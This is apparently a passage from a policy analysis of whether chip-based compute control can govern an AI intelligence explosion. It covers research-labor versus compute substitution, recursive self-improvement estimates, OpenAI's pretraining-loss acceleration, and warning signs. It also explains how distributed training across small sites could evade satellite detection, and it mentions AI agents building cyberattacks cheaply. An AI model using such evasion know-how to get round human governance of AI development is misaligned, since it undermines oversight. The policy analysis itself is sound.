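Here *A* is the quality of algorithms, *K* is the compute used for experiments, and *L* is the research labor of people and AI systems. *θ* sets the overall speed, *φ* captures how earlier progress affects later discoveries, and *λ* accounts for duplicated effort. The function *F* combines labor and compute into research effort, and its most important parameter is *σ*, which measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other.

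If labor and compute carry equal weight and labor grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, research effort grows about 35-fold when *σ* is 2.58, but less than twofold when *σ* is 0.5. An explosion is plausible if *σ* is above 1, because it then requires only *φ* + *λ* > 1. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion requires *φ* > 1, which would make progress explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

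Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the staffing and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought much more of it per employee, which gives a *σ* of 2.58. But training runs also grew, so an experiment near the frontier needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, *σ* was about zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support both sides. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute.

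If experiments need many chips, compute control keeps working during a takeoff, because a government could slow research by cutting the supply of chips, however many AI researchers a company could run. If labor can replace experiments, control still limits the number of AI researchers, but only briefly. A 90% cut in chips would be offset once AI researchers needed a tenth as much compute to run, which would take about two years if efficiency tripled every year. Epoch AI gives roughly a 15% chance to a takeoff in which software improves 100,000-fold in a year. At that speed, the cut would be offset in about ten weeks, and the 5,000-fold gap for 16 chips would close in about nine months.

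Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether such a feedback loop has already begun. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, they calculate that progress could accelerate by itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest about 9% since coding agents appeared, though the effect has been growing.

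That threshold applies if methods improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research inputs still grow threefold, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. The conclusion changes with one poorly measured number, which is a reason to distrust it either way.

A tenfold rate may overstate what research can achieve with a fixed number of chips, if many past gains appeared only because training runs grew. Epoch AI considers this dependence on larger runs a substantial bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the correction is small because companies probably measure their gains every few months, before their training compute has grown much. In his invented year-long example, a company triples its training compute and measures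 a gain of about 3.3-fold from better methods. With compute fixed, the gain would be 2.5-fold, which is still rapid. Companies could settle this by publishing their gains both with and without compute growth.

Some models of takeoff do not address the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Its results therefore apply only if neither shortage is serious, and the two sides disagree about whether that is true.

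### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

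If AI systems caused the change by finding better methods, compute control is losing value sooner than the older estimates imply. In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter called gw (2026) suggests a less alarming explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused compute all at once. If so, the jump was a one-off, and chips were an important part of it.

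The measurement is also in some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the result is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits the test text was short. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result.

A similar argument applies to Anthropic's recent acceleration on the capabilities index. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak to explain the first change, so both may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning. These explanations are at least as plausible as a self-improving loop, but they do not rule one out. Knowing each model's training compute would help distinguish between these possibilities, but OpenAI's loss figures alone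 do not reveal it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on limits to pretraining loss and not to cross each one until they can monitor their models better. Such a limit would cover an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Inspectors would also need access to a model to measure its loss, so a loss limit cannot replace the search for hidden chips.

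### Scattered training and heavier inference

Developers can now train one model at several distant sites. Each site trains its own copy, and the sites average their changes after hundreds of steps instead of after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, sending one set of changes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, which is manageable if the sites do it once a day.

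Memory sets a lower limit on the size of each site. Training a model that large in the usual way takes roughly 16 terabytes of memory, about the total in 200 H100s. Fifty sites of that size could perform 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP in a year if they lost no efficiency, and satellites would probably find none of them. Public examples of scattered training are still far smaller. Scattering the chips weakens satellite searches and threats of sabotage, but it does not reduce the total number a project needs, so export controls, production caps and chip registries would still limit the project.

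Growing use of inference has mixed effects on the value of compute control. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links faster progress to a period when companies began using more compute at inference and more reinforcement learning. One of its four measures, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that much progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to run. If the best performance depends on heavy inference, a country or company that has the model but few chips cannot use it widely at that level.

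AI research is becoming one of these heavy uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Rules that covered this inference could slow a takeoff that training thresholds would miss. They would do much less to prevent a single crime, which may need little compute. Scher mentions research in which AI agents produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each, enough to rent one chip for about 12 hours at $2 an hour.

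### Signs that the useful period is closing

Several observations would suggest that control of chips is about to lose much of its value:

- **Cheaper copies.** The least compute that matches a fixed capability falls more than tenfold a year for several years, even in models that did not learn from a larger one.
- **Progress without more chips.** A leading company keeps its compute for training and experiments flat, and its models improve as fast as before. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
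- **A stronger feedback loop.** Each point on the capabilities index raises research productivity by more than 15%, so that even the more cautious calculation predicts acceleration.
- **Loss that keeps falling.** OpenAI's pretraining loss continues to drop at its 2026 rate after the company has used up its backlog of research and compute. If gw is right, the fall should slow down.
- **Large scattered runs.** Someone trains a model close to the frontier at sites with fewer than 1,000 chips each, over ordinary internet connections.
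- **Chinese supply.** China's output of AI chips starts to grow faster than Nvidia's.

Governments might notice some of these signs late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Companies hold the most informative figures: how much compute they used for each new model and for experiments, and what the same methods achieve at a smaller scale. A rule requiring companies to report these figures confidentially every few months would give governments some warning while large training runs are still easy to find.
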